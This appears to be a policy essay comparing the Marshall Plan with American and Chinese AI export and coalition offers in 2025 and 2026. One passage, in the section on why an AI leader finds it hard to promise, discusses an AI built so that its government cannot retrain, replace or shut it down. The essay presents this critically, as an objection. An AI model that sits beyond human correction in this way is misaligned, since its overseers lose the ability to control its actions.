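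| Amodei, 2026 | Coalition members, mainly to one another | Chips, trade, faster drug approval, joint defence | Common standards, no AI repression, denying chips to adversaries | None |
| OpenAI | A company, with US government backing | Data centres, localised ChatGPT, part of a start-up fund | Investment in Stargate | The New Deal, the "financial rails" |

### Motives for sharing and what to share

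The people in this table want different things from sharing. Clare, Manning and Dennis find three motives in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary of a report from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Some people want growth and development in countries that AI would otherwise reach late. Others want those countries to build and control their own AI, which the paper calls technological self-determination. The third motive is geopolitical: winning partners, countering a rival, getting states to adopt safety standards, or reducing the harm from losing a race.

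Nearly everyone who cites the Marshall Plan or Atoms for Peace puts the geopolitical motive first or close to it. O'Keefe also calls using AI's gains to lift the whole world economy a moral imperative. Self-determination gets much less emphasis than either motive, though OpenAI promises that local data centres will help countries control their data.

The report also describes three methods, and each motive favours a different one.

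- Sharing resources means giving others what they need to develop AI, such as compute, data and training. Governments could pool computers as European states pool equipment for particle physics at the CERN laboratory. This does the most for self-determination, but it could spread dangerous capabilities and slow progress at the frontier.
- Sharing access means letting more people use existing systems, for example through lower prices in poorer countries or export finance. It is probably the easiest to arrange, but it needs safeguards against misuse.
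- Sharing profits means distributing part of the money. A fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay dividends around the world. Recipients could spend the money as they liked but would gain no say over the technology, and companies may not want to pay.

Marshall aid was closest to sharing profits, since the United States paid Europe's bills out of its own wealth. The study tours were a small case of sharing resources. Most of the AI proposals rely on shared access, in which the recipient uses something the giver keeps, and the Marshall Plan had no real equivalent of this.

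Clare and colleagues also give reasons why sharing might be unnecessary or fail. Markets may spread AI without help. Users in more than 150 countries had already downloaded open models, which anyone can run, hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using advanced models online was falling fast. Sharing could fail if companies refuse to give up profits or governments refuse to share what they regard as a strategic asset.

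They also warn that some arrangements would leave recipients dependent on the leading AI states, which could use that dependence to influence them. They note that a state with geopolitical aims may see this as an advantage. Because of this risk, the form of the aid matters as much to a recipient as its size. A country with domestic data centres is still exposed if a foreign company can withdraw the model that runs in them, whereas an open-weight model, once downloaded, keeps working even after a dispute with its developer.

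## American AI offers and the pressure to choose sides, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025, the American offer to other governments has looked more like OpenAI's than like the Marshall Plan. American companies supply AI systems, foreign buyers mostly pay for them, and American officials help arrange the deals. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exporting the whole "stack" of American AI technology, from chips to applications, so that other countries would not turn to China. President Trump issued an executive order on the subject, and in October the International Trade Administration (2025), an agency of the Commerce Department, asked for public comments on the resulting American AI Exports Program. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international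 trade, justified the program by saying that American leadership in AI depended on the ability to export it to allies.

### What an export package contains

A group of companies, called a consortium, puts together a package that American diplomats can offer to any foreign government or firm. The rules for these packages are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Each package must cover five layers:

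1. chips, servers, cloud services and other infrastructure
2. systems for collecting and labelling data
3. AI models
4. security
5. applications for a particular use, such as health care or farming

The software company Salesforce, for example, offers AI agents that run in its own cloud, on its own models or other companies'.

The company leading a consortium must be American, and at least 51 percent of the value of the hardware should come from manufacturing in the United States. For a $100 million hospital system with $60 million of hardware, American manufacturing should account for at least $30.6 million. Many packages would struggle to reach this share because Taiwanese factories make most advanced chips. That may be why the Commerce Department treats the figure as a presumption, so a package can qualify without meeting it or fail despite meeting it.

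Americans must also own and control at least 51 percent of any company whose model is in a package. An open-weight model qualifies if an American-controlled company deploys and supports it, but no consortium may use one from a "country of concern", which rules out Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. This ban restricts what the consortia can sell, but a buyer could still run a Chinese model on other computers.

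A foreign company may be the main supplier of the hardware or the models only in exceptional cases, and only in a package for its home country. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin research institute GPPi, gives the example of Mistral, a French AI company, which could supply the models in a package for France. It could not be the main supplier in a package for Morocco.

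The commerce secretary decides, without a scoring system, whether each application serves the national interest. An application is stronger if it targets a market where buyers are choosing between American and Chinese technology. GPPi warns that so much discretion leaves room for cronyism.

Consortia had submitted 78 applications by the summer deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Officials said this was more than they had expected, but former Commerce officials told Politico that it was far fewer than expected. The U.S. Department of Commerce chose the first 33 on 16 November, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). By then it had replaced "AI" in the programme's name with "SI", for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. On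 30 November it began taking applications for single deals. These need to cover only the layers that the customer wants, according to the department's website for the programme.

### The additions announced in India

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, presented the programme to foreign governments in New Delhi in February 2026. He said American companies could build large, independent AI infrastructure in their countries: "They build it; it's yours." Kratsios (2026) argued in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that developing countries faced the extra obstacles of lacking the money for AI and the technical skill to deploy it.

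He announced four additions to the programme, which the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists:

- The National Champions Initiative would bring partner countries' leading AI companies into the packages sold there.
- The Tech Prosperity Corps, a branch of the Peace Corps, would send volunteers to help public services use AI.
- New financing would come from a World Bank fund started by the US Treasury and from American agencies, including the Export-Import Bank and the Development Finance Corporation.
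- The National Institute of Standards and Technology would work on common, secure standards for AI agents.

Kratsios named no sum of money for any of these. He also told the delegates that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, and that he hoped AI would become an occasion for bilateral diplomacy.

### How much is gift and how much is sale

Kratsios described the programme as "sharing" American AI, but most of it is for sale.

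| Part of the offer | What the partner receives | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Export packages | Chips, models, security, applications | The buyer |
| Export-Import Bank and Development Finance Corporation | Mostly loans, investment and insurance | Mostly the buyer, over time |
| Millennium Challenge Corporation and Trade and Development Agency | Usually grants for development projects and project studies | The United States |
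| World Bank fund | Help in overcoming obstacles to adopting AI | Contributors to the fund |
| Tech Prosperity Corps | Volunteers' time | The United States |
| Priority review of export licences | A quicker decision on controlled goods such as chips | Nobody, beyond the cost of officials' time |

A cheap loan is partly a gift. If a government borrows $100 million for ten years at 4 percent when it would otherwise have paid 7 percent, it saves $3 million a year. Those savings are worth about $21 million today, so roughly a fifth of the loan is a gift. Washington has promised much less. The consortia get referrals to the lending agencies, each of which applies its own standards. The International Trade Administration states that choosing a package guarantees neither financing nor an export licence.

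Washington gives rich buyers permission to buy advanced chips. Under a deal that the U.S. Department of Commerce announced on 23 November in *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), companies may export up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar by the end of 2028, two-thirds of them for data centres that American companies will operate there. Qatar had earlier agreed to an economic partnership that includes investment in the United States, so money is flowing to America under both deals.

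Sales can still win partners if the buyers could not have got the goods without Washington's help. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the administration should use the programme as a tool of foreign policy instead of approving deals that companies would have made anyway. A government has little reason to feel indebted to Washington for buying what an American company was already trying to sell it. GPPi also warns that the programme could approve deals that would have happened anyway, and adds that officials might claim them as political victories.

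### Pax Silica and the statement of June 2026

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a non-binding coalition to secure supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. The department wants members to take part in joint projects, coordinate export controls and depend less on China. Japan, Australia and South Korea joined, and Germany and the European Union followed in June 2026. So did Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of critical minerals and is the first member in Central Asia. By August the coalition had about two dozen members. That month the State Department launched a scheme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

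In June, 35 countries, including some that had not joined Pax Silica but wanted to work with Washington on AI, also signed a broader AI Opportunity Statement. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, announced the signatures. According to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, he also called digital sovereignty, the push for homegrown AI infrastructure, "backward and counterproductive".

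Four months earlier, in New Delhi, Kratsios had promised to help partners achieve "real AI sovereignty". He meant that a country should own and use the best technology available, which he thought was American, and he too warned against trying to build everything at home. The two officials therefore disagreed less than it seems. But a government that wanted its own AI industry could have taken Kratsios's promise as encouragement and the later remarks in Washington as a rebuke.

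### The limits on Anthropic's models

In 2026 allies learned that Washington was willing to limit their access to American models. The government put export controls on Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, Anthropic's most advanced models. The AI industry was still dealing with the consequences when the 35 countries signed the June statement. The government had lifted the controls by 20 August, according to GPPi.

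Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser, said in June that the whole industry was "kind of frozen in place" while it waited for a more coherent policy. The European Union responded by stressing digital sovereignty. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that it was too early to tell what such decisions would mean for the spread of American technology. His country wanted "strategic autonomy" through cooperation with partners it trusted.

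Many allies had been worried for some time. Scott and Pan (2026), writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, report in *Allies and partners* that Europeans and others feared an American "kill switch", with which Washington might shut down their AI systems to force them into a diplomatic agreement. They recommend combining American technology with that of allies, and giving partners firmer assurances that services will continue during a political dispute. In early 2026 they still saw governments favouring local suppliers over American ones as more a risk than a reality. Washington restored allies' access when it lifted the controls, but it did not promise that it would not cut them off again.

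### China's coalition and its open-weight models

In July 2026 the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and promoted China's open-weight models as an alternative to American technology. By then several of these models were nearly as capable as the best American ones and much cheaper to use.

A government that downloads a Chinese open-weight model can keep it whatever Beijing later decides, while access to a closed American model lasts only as long as its developer and Washington allow. American companies also publish open-weight models, and Kratsios included them in his offer, but the models Washington restricted were the strongest American ones.

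Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, expected the controls on Anthropic to push much of the world, "at least on the margin", towards Chinese open-weight models. Emily Weinstein, another former department official, warned that accepting China's offer could create dependence too. She noted that China often supplies infrastructure along with the models, free or at much lower cost. If that infrastructure does not work with American systems, a country that has built on it will find switching expensive. These were predictions, and neither had figures on how many governments had switched.

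China may also hold back its best models. In August, Reuters reported, in a story that The Jerusalem Post (2026) carried, that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of them. Such limits could stop China from publishing new models abroad, but people would still have the ones they had already downloaded.

### The draft letter and Kazakhstan

According to the same report, the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," officials wrote. They said that signing Pax Silica's founding declaration was a commitment incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." They did not mention China, but Reuters understood them to mean WAICO, and an American official confirmed that Washington was about to tell countries to choose.

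Kazakhstan, which has a long border with China, was the only country that Reuters knew to have joined both coalitions. Its membership of Pax Silica mattered to Washington because of its minerals. China has a near-monopoly on several critical minerals and has used it to retaliate against American tariffs. Expelling Kazakhstan would lose Washington a possible alternative supplier, but making an exception would show the other 34 countries that the rule was negotiable. After 1947, Washington accepted that Finland and Yugoslavia would not take its side and lent them money anyway.

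The letter would also have gone to countries that had signed the June statement without joining Pax Silica. There must have been at least ten or so of these, since the letter had 35 addressees and Pax Silica had about two dozen members. The State Department would have been warning them not to combine WAICO with a coalition they had not yet joined.

The draft was undated, and in August Reuters could not find out when the State Department would send it or whether officials would change it first. The department refused to comment on a leaked document. The Chinese embassy in Washington said that politicising technology would hold back AI around the world.

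### Objections in Europe and the Philippines

In the autumn Washington proposed turning Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported on 12 November that EU countries found the definitions vague, disliked the American use of "superintelligence", and feared losing some freedom to make their own rules. Vague definitions could limit that freedom, because a government that promises to protect "sensitive technologies" without knowing which ones could later face demands to restrict trade it wants to keep.

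In the Philippines, protesters objected to an industrial and data hub that the government had agreed to develop as part of Pax Silica. The site, at New Clark City, is about two hours from Manila and the size of some 3,000 football fields. More than 70 organisations formed a Network Opposed to Pax Silica. They argue that the project would strain scarce water and electricity and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. Tens of thousands of people had joined protests by mid-November, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026). The government estimates that the hub would use up to 90 million litres of water a day, enough to supply the homes of 600,000 people at 150 litres each.

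### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026) lists them as the United States, Britain, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. No member of the European Union signed, though Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to sign within days.

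The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technology, including the materials, parts and know-how needed to make it, especially where a hostile country could gain a military or intelligence advantage. They also agreed to protect infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and communications networks. They adopted a common framework for identifying these assets, which did not go as far as CoCom's agreed lists of banned goods in the 1950s. They planned five working groups, on innovation policy, the use of AI in industry, supply chains, "security hubs" and resilience.

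Four days later, a new American rule restricted chip exports to five countries, including one of the signatories. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) required a licence for exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, because the Commerce Department saw a high risk that the chips would be diverted. The rule was also meant to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models by renting computing power in other countries' data centres.

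American companies can send chips to their own data centres in the five countries without the new licence, as long as they report on them. A Singaporean company building an identical data centre in Singapore would have to ask for permission. This makes it harder to keep Kratsios's promise that partners would own their infrastructure. The licence rule also affects countries that Washington is trying to win over. GPPi expected the export programme to concentrate on large markets where Chinese companies were already strong, such as Brazil and Indonesia.

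The Bureau of Industry and Security used the same rule to repeal the Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had written to limit chip exports. In New Delhi, Kratsios had told his hosts that the Diffusion Rule had prevented AI exports and put India in a second tier. The bureau said nobody had ever enforced it.

### Who has aligned so far

| Country | Commitment to the American side | Complication |
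|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Joined Pax Silica in June | Also joined WAICO |
| Germany | Joined Pax Silica in June | Not among the first ten signatories in San Francisco |
| Philippines | Agreed to host a hub | Large protests |
| Singapore | Signed in San Francisco | Needed licences for advanced chips four days later |
| United Arab Emirates | Signed in San Francisco | Wants "strategic autonomy" |
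| Qatar | Signed in San Francisco | None reported. The chip deal followed eight days later |

The American offers seem to have created few new alignments. Four of the nine governments that signed with the United States in San Francisco (Australia, Japan, South Korea and Britain) have had defence treaties with it for decades. Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the Emirates also had close military ties with Washington before 2025. India is the most surprising signatory because it has traditionally avoided alliances, but it had been moving closer to the United States for years. The amount of Marshall aid a country received was also a poor guide to whether it joined NATO. Qatar signed shortly before its chip deal, so the prospect of chips may have influenced it, but the timing cannot prove this.

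There is also little sign that the offers have pulled anyone away from China. Kazakhstan, which had the most direct reason to choose, belonged to both coalitions in August. An earlier American campaign to keep Chinese equipment out of 5G networks had mixed results, as GPPi notes, even though that equipment was easier to identify than a model anyone can download. Washington was itself dealing with Beijing. Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen in the week of the San Francisco signing, with AI and technology trade among the issues between them.

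The export programme has had almost no time to win partners. The Commerce Department chose the first packages only in mid-November, and governments usually take months or years to buy a system of this size. The agencies have not shown how cheap their loans will be, and the San Francisco working groups have only just been planned. China could also close its best models before many countries depend on them. Partners would then have to ask how long they can count on having Chinese models, as they now do with American ones.

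## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

In 1948 France worried about the next vote in Congress on Marshall Plan aid, but it could keep the American wheat already delivered. A ministry that runs on an American AI service could lose access to it. An offer of AI abundance would also meet a different need, come from different suppliers and face a stronger rival than the Marshall Plan did.

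| Feature | Marshall Plan | AI today | Effect on an offer of AI abundance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Dollars, for about four years | Chips, power, skills and models, with no end in sight | Mixed. Partners stay interested but remain dependent |
| Gift | Goods that the recipient kept | Mostly access to a service | Helps the giver set conditions, hurts trust |
| Giver | A government agency | Private companies that need government permission | Mostly hurts |
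| Recipients | 16 countries, mostly with skilled workers and working institutions | Potentially the whole world | Helps with industrial allies, hurts elsewhere |
| End date | June 1952 | None | Hurts |
| Danger of arming the recipient | Limited to a few industries | Present in any very capable general model | Hurts |
| The rival's counteroffer | Some grain and trade treaties | Models nearly as good, at little cost | Hurts |

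### What the recipients lack

The Congressional Research Service describes the countries in the plan as "recovering, not developing from scratch". They had most of the people and natural resources they needed and mainly lacked capital. Europe no longer needed aid once it exported enough to earn its own dollars.

Rich countries that have fallen behind in AI can usually buy chips, but they struggle to put them to work quickly. In 2025 the European Union had less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI computing, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The paper models the same 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. A one-year delay cost the American version about $550 million over its life, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. It takes roughly 24 months to get from approval to running chips in the United States and 42 in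 Germany, where the electricity grid is congested. An American grant would not shorten the wait in Germany. France had a similar problem in 1947, when farmers held back grain because of domestic prices and the franc.

Poorer countries today lack more than Western Europe did when it received Marshall aid. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) lists gaps in education, infrastructure and technical skill, along with uncertain regulation. A free subscription to an AI model fills none of these gaps. Under the Marshall Plan, American training in Italy also seldom reached the weakest firms.

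Recipients of AI wealth whose need was lasting would always be waiting for the next decision in Washington, whereas European governments were in that position for four years. A lasting need may therefore suit a giver who wants lasting partners less well than it seems to.

### Access instead of goods

Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that countries cannot stockpile AI capabilities. Access can also end abruptly. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that when Washington barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models in June, the company suspended the models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

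Lending access to AI gives Washington much finer control than Hoffman had at the ECA, where stopping a country's aid might have brought down its government. Washington could withdraw one AI capability, or one ministry's account. It would lose little by carrying out such a threat, which makes the threat easier to believe but also gives recipients more reason to look for a substitute.

A finished model also costs little to copy, though running it takes chips and electricity. In 1949 the OEEC's members could not agree on how to divide the dollars, since every dollar for Italy was one fewer for Austria. Countries would have to compete only for computing time, not for copies of a model. This makes generosity cheaper for the United States, but also for China, which lets anyone download models close to the best, whereas Stalin's counteroffer to Czechoslovakia in 1947 was mainly grain.

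The short life of AI equipment makes it hard to set an end date for the aid. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for computing equipment. If the United States gave a country such a campus, about $27 billion of the gift would be chips and servers, which operators replace every three to six years. The country would then need $4.6 billion to $9.1 billion a year to keep the campus up to date. The models running there would also fall behind without updates from their developer.

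Machine tools wore out too, but they made cars and tractors that Britain could sell for dollars. An AI campus could likewise pay for its own replacement if local firms used it to make products that sold abroad. South Korea or Germany could probably manage this. A country that used its computing mainly for rural clinics would need help for as long as it wanted the clinics to have AI.

### The companies and the danger of arming the recipient

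The American government bought Marshall Plan goods from private firms and gave them away. It could do the same with AI by paying companies to serve foreign users, but so far the companies mostly sell to those who can pay. Wiaterek and Snoeij note that low expected profits and regulatory risks discourage companies from investing in poorer countries.

Companies might also resist aid that helped foreign competitors. The ECA held back European refineries, which benefited American oil companies, but it accepted the competition in other industries. It helped Europeans rebuild their merchant fleets, and by the end of 1949 it had approved more than $167 million of steel mill projects, most of them using a rolling process still rare in Europe. It also annoyed American businessmen by insisting that Europeans buy what they could from one another before turning to the United States. The AI export programme,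 by contrast, favours American-made hardware.

Commercial interest can also protect recipients. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that AI companies want foreign customers and would gain a stronger position against their own government by building data centres abroad. A company with billions of dollars of equipment in Japan has a reason to lobby against cutting Japan off.

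Aid in 1948 could also arm a recipient, but officials could deal with that danger by refusing particular projects, such as the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt. A very capable general AI model is harder to separate into safe and dangerous parts, because the skills that help a programmer repair software also help an attacker break into it.

Lending AI access that the giver can monitor is safer, but owning the systems would make the recipient more secure. The Marshall Plan's planners seldom had to make this choice in 1948, because wheat and cotton were safe to give and impossible to take back.

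### The Marshall Plan at today's scale

The Marshall Plan's share of national output is a better measure of how much the United States gave up than its inflation-adjusted total, because the US economy has grown enormously since then. The George C. Marshall Foundation (2026) puts that share at about 5 percent, but this compares several years of aid with a single year's output. The share is lower when the aid is spread over the years in which it was available. Adjusting only for inflation makes the plan look small, at $143 billion in 2017 dollars for the whole programme, according to the Congressional Research Service.

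*Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Total, Transactions*, a table in the Federal Reserve's public database, FRED, lists American output as $274.5 billion in 1948, $272.5 billion in 1949, $299.8 billion in 1950 and $346.9 billion in 1951. The ECA had $6.2 billion to spend in its first budget period, from April 1948 to June 1949, which was 1.8 percent of the roughly $342 billion the country produced in those fifteen months. The share was 1.4 percent the next year, 0.7 percent the year after that, and 1.3 percent over the whole 39 months.

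These shares can be converted into current dollars by taking American output in 2026 as about $32 trillion. The administration's National Security Strategy put output at $30 trillion, and BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that output in current dollars was growing at 6.2 percent a year.

| Spending | Share of US output | Amount at 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
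| Marshall Plan, first fifteen months | 1.8% | $580 billion a year |
| Marshall Plan, July 1949 to June 1950 | 1.4% | $450 billion a year |
| Marshall Plan, July 1950 to June 1951 | 0.7% | $220 billion a year |
| Marshall Plan, average | 1.3% | $420 billion a year |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, 2026 | 2.5% | More than $800 billion |
| Public money for the EU's AI "gigafactories", in total | 0.04% | About $12 billion |

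Van Nieuwerburgh's company figure includes some spending abroad and some that has little to do with AI, but national statistics are consistent with it. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) reports that American business investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data centre buildings reached 2.5 percent of output in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3 percent from 2009 to 2024. The increase alone is about as large, relative to the economy, as the Marshall Plan was.

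The United States can thus find money on this scale, but companies are spending it in the hope of a return. In 2026, their capital spending is set to exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. They currently have no surplus to share, so taxpayers would have to fund a gift.

The United States has announced no total for its AI offers, and the $12 billion in the table is European spending on European computers. From 2013 to 2016, American development and humanitarian aid worldwide came to $138 billion in 2017 dollars, or about $35 billion a year. A programme with the Marshall Plan's share of output would be more than ten times as large. Marshall aid took 13 percent of the federal budget in its first year, while all foreign assistance took 0.8 percent in 2016.

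A sum of $420 billion a year would pay for about ten one-gigawatt campuses. All the publicly reported major AI data centres in Europe have less computing power combined than one Amazon site in Indiana, so ten campuses a year would transform the position of America's allies. Sharing access to existing models would cost far less, but it would leave recipients as exposed to a cut-off as they were in June.

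### Why a leader in AI finds it hard to promise

Congress would not commit itself for more than a year at a time, but Europeans in 1948 could expect America's interest in them to last, because Washington wanted Western Europe strong enough to resist the Soviet Union.

An AI leader's interest in its partners may not last. Suppose an ally supplies the United States with chip-making machines worth $50 billion a year to the Americans, in return for access to the best American models, which costs the Americans $20 billion a year to provide. The United States gains $30 billion a year from the bargain. After five years, American AI has designed better machines and American factories can build them, so keeping the bargain now costs the United States $20 billion a year and brings in nothing.

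The ally can foresee that Washington would have no reason to keep a promise of access after the fifth year. It may still trade machines for access year by year while both sides benefit. But if Washington asks it to shut down its own AI programme in return for permanent access, it should refuse, even though both would gain if the promise were reliable, because it could not easily rebuild the programme if Washington broke its promise.

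How serious this is depends on how far ahead the leader gets. Forethought imagines an extreme case in which American companies develop AI far beyond human ability and the United States produces 99 percent of the world's output. It also gives a reason to expect a smaller share. AI creates value only in combination with factories, skilled people, suppliers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If several AI companies compete on price, much of the gain will go to those who provide these things, and Washington will still need them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that the United States currently needs its allies' electricity, land and manufacturing, because grid connections are slow and local opposition to data centres is growing.

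Moving in small steps limits what either side can lose, but it only works while the leader still wants the next delivery.

Shared institutions might last longer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency that would spread the benefits of AI and check that countries regulate the most powerful systems. Only countries whose rules the agency had certified would be able to import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks this could be easier to enforce than nuclear controls, because one to three companies dominate many steps in the chip supply chain, while each controlled nuclear product has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Since Taiwanese factories make most advanced chips, the rule could in principle bind even the United States until it could make enough of its own.

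Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies train the most advanced models in a joint project. Partners would contribute their own scientists and money, so they would not depend wholly on a promise of access. They would still have to trust the country hosting the computers. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if powerful models could be trained without enormous amounts of computing.

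The most reliable way to make a promise believable is to give something the giver cannot take back. Data centres on allied soil partly meet this condition. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a host government can tax and inspect the operator and require it to work with local partners. They compare hosts to oil exporters, since a country or bloc with even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI computing could do real damage by taking it offline. But a host does not control the models, and it still needs foreign chips.

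Forethought considers stronger measures. Allies could buy large shareholdings in AI companies in return for guaranteed access. They could also demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington broke the agreement. No American government is likely to accept these soon, and a dispute over whether someone had broken the agreement could become very dangerous.

Its most ambitious idea is to build extremely capable AI that refuses to help attack or coerce other countries. The United States would give up an option it may not want anyway, and other countries would have less reason to fear Washington. Forethought itself raises the main objection, that the commitment would bind Washington only if it could not retrain, replace or shut down the system. That would mean permanently handing military and political power to an AI. Inspectors would have to judge whether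 the AI or its government would win a struggle, which is much harder than checking how a model was trained.

Marshall Plan recipients had little need for such devices because much of their aid could not be taken back once delivered. The closest equivalents in AI are model weights, chips and the skills to use them, which would also make the recipient more powerful.

### The middle powers' case for keeping a choice

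Japan, South Korea and the larger European countries are often called middle powers in this debate because they have advanced industries but cannot match the United States or China in AI. Brookings argues that they should keep buying American technology while maintaining enough capacity of their own to change suppliers. Otherwise, decisions in Washington or Beijing could limit their choices in defence, health and industry, even while they remained formally independent.

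Middle powers would concentrate on areas where buyers care more about who controls a system than about its price, such as electricity grids, hospitals, railways and defence factories. China would win a contest on price, since it installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. European, Japanese and Korean firms have factory data and engineering skill that neither superpower can easily copy. For other uses, middle powers would keep open-weight models as a fallback and write software that could move between providers' computers.

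Brookings argues that governments should pay for much of this through purchases they already make. EU public authorities buy about 2 trillion euros of goods and services a year, 200 times the public money for the gigafactories. If they committed part of that spending in advance to suppliers from participating countries, those suppliers could borrow against the orders, as Airbus did in its early days.

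The plan has weaknesses. Brookings estimates that it would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while Europe's existing programmes could provide tens of billions. Gaia-X, an earlier European attempt to build a shared cloud, spent years on standards and never produced a competitor to the American companies. Japan's Noetra project, funded by 44 companies and organisations to build AI for robots, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it would remain subject to American export rules.

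Washington might also object to a joint effort by Tokyo, Seoul and Brussels. Brookings warns that officials could apply the State Department's draft letter, which never names China, to such an effort. In 1950, by contrast, Washington helped pay for the European Payments Union, even though the union's members favoured one another's goods over American ones.

Forethought and Brookings disagree about where the middle powers' strength lies. Forethought advises them to threaten, as a last resort, to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China if Washington denies them its best AI. It argues that without a believable alternative, they can only ask for favours. Brookings thinks that using these supplies as a weapon would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. The threat might work once, while American companies still depend on Dutch and Japanese machines. But it could also persuade Washington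 to replace those suppliers sooner, and Europe would lose much of its value as an ally if it supplied China.

Poorer countries have fewer such goods to withhold. Wiaterek and Snoeij compare AI sharing to foreign aid, but say few middle powers supply AI, so a country that dislikes both the American and the Chinese terms has few other suppliers. They suggest India could use the size of its market to demand access to advanced models and the means to develop its own.

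A choice of supplier need not weaken the American offer. A government that can switch to an alternative within a few months can accept American technology with less fear, because it would lose less if Washington cut it off.

### Partners or blocs

One argument that sharing would win partners is that the United States needs things from its allies that it barely needed in 1948, including lithography machines and advanced memory chips, so sharing could be a trade that benefits both sides every year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also warn that if Washington does not lead a coalition, others will make their own arrangements. France and the United Arab Emirates are already planning a joint data centre venture worth more than $30 billion. No foreign power has an army in Kazakhstan that could force it to refuse an American offer, as the Soviet Union had in Poland in 1947.

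Nearly every current proposal treats the offer to partners as a means of beating China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want a coalition of democracies to outcompete authoritarian states, and Amodei wants one that denies those states chips. A rival that cares about its relative power and status will see even generous terms for others as a loss. It can respond with its own offer, as China did with WAICO, which began with 29 members. The countries in between then face two sets of standards, two kinds of infrastructure and growing pressure to choose.

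The rivalry also provides much of the motive for generosity. Forethought's advice to middle powers assumes that the United States needs them to beat China. In 1948 the communist takeover in Prague made it easier to pass the aid bill. A leader without a rival might have less reason to share, so supporters of sharing cannot simply hope for the rivalry to end.

Whether an offer produces partners or blocs probably depends mostly on its terms. It is more likely to win partners if recipients keep what they receive, can also buy from others, and have some say in the rules. It also helps if they fear the rival for reasons of their own, as Western Europeans feared the Soviet Union. An offer is more likely to harden blocs if it demands exclusive loyalty, reaches countries on the rival's border, or involves technology with clear military uses. Of these conditions, Washington can most easily change exclusivity.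 The current offers mostly let the giver cut off access, and the draft letter of August would have added a demand for exclusivity.

### An offer that a rival could accept

Stalin refused the joint programme in 1947, but he had at least been interested in American credits. China needs no charity and gives aid itself. It would most like to get advanced chips from the United States, but Washington withholds them because they would strengthen China's military and its AI companies. Washington is therefore unlikely to offer China a gift it would value highly.

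A narrower exchange looks possible. The two governments could trade methods for testing dangerous capabilities, or both pay into a fund to buy computing power for poorer countries. Both would have to accept the same inspections, since inspecting only one side would repeat what Molotov objected to in Paris.

Timing would matter too. Belfield's joint project leaves agreements with adversaries to the last of its five phases, after the allies have combined their efforts. By then the allies might be so far ahead that China would have little reason to trust their promises. China could more easily trust an agreement made while the two sides are close, but each side would still hope to win outright and would have less reason to settle.

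If China will not join an American offer, the United States could still design one that China would tolerate, as the Soviet Union tolerated American loans to Finland and Marshall aid to Austria. Letting Kazakhstan belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO would be a similar arrangement, provided that it excluded the most sensitive technology.
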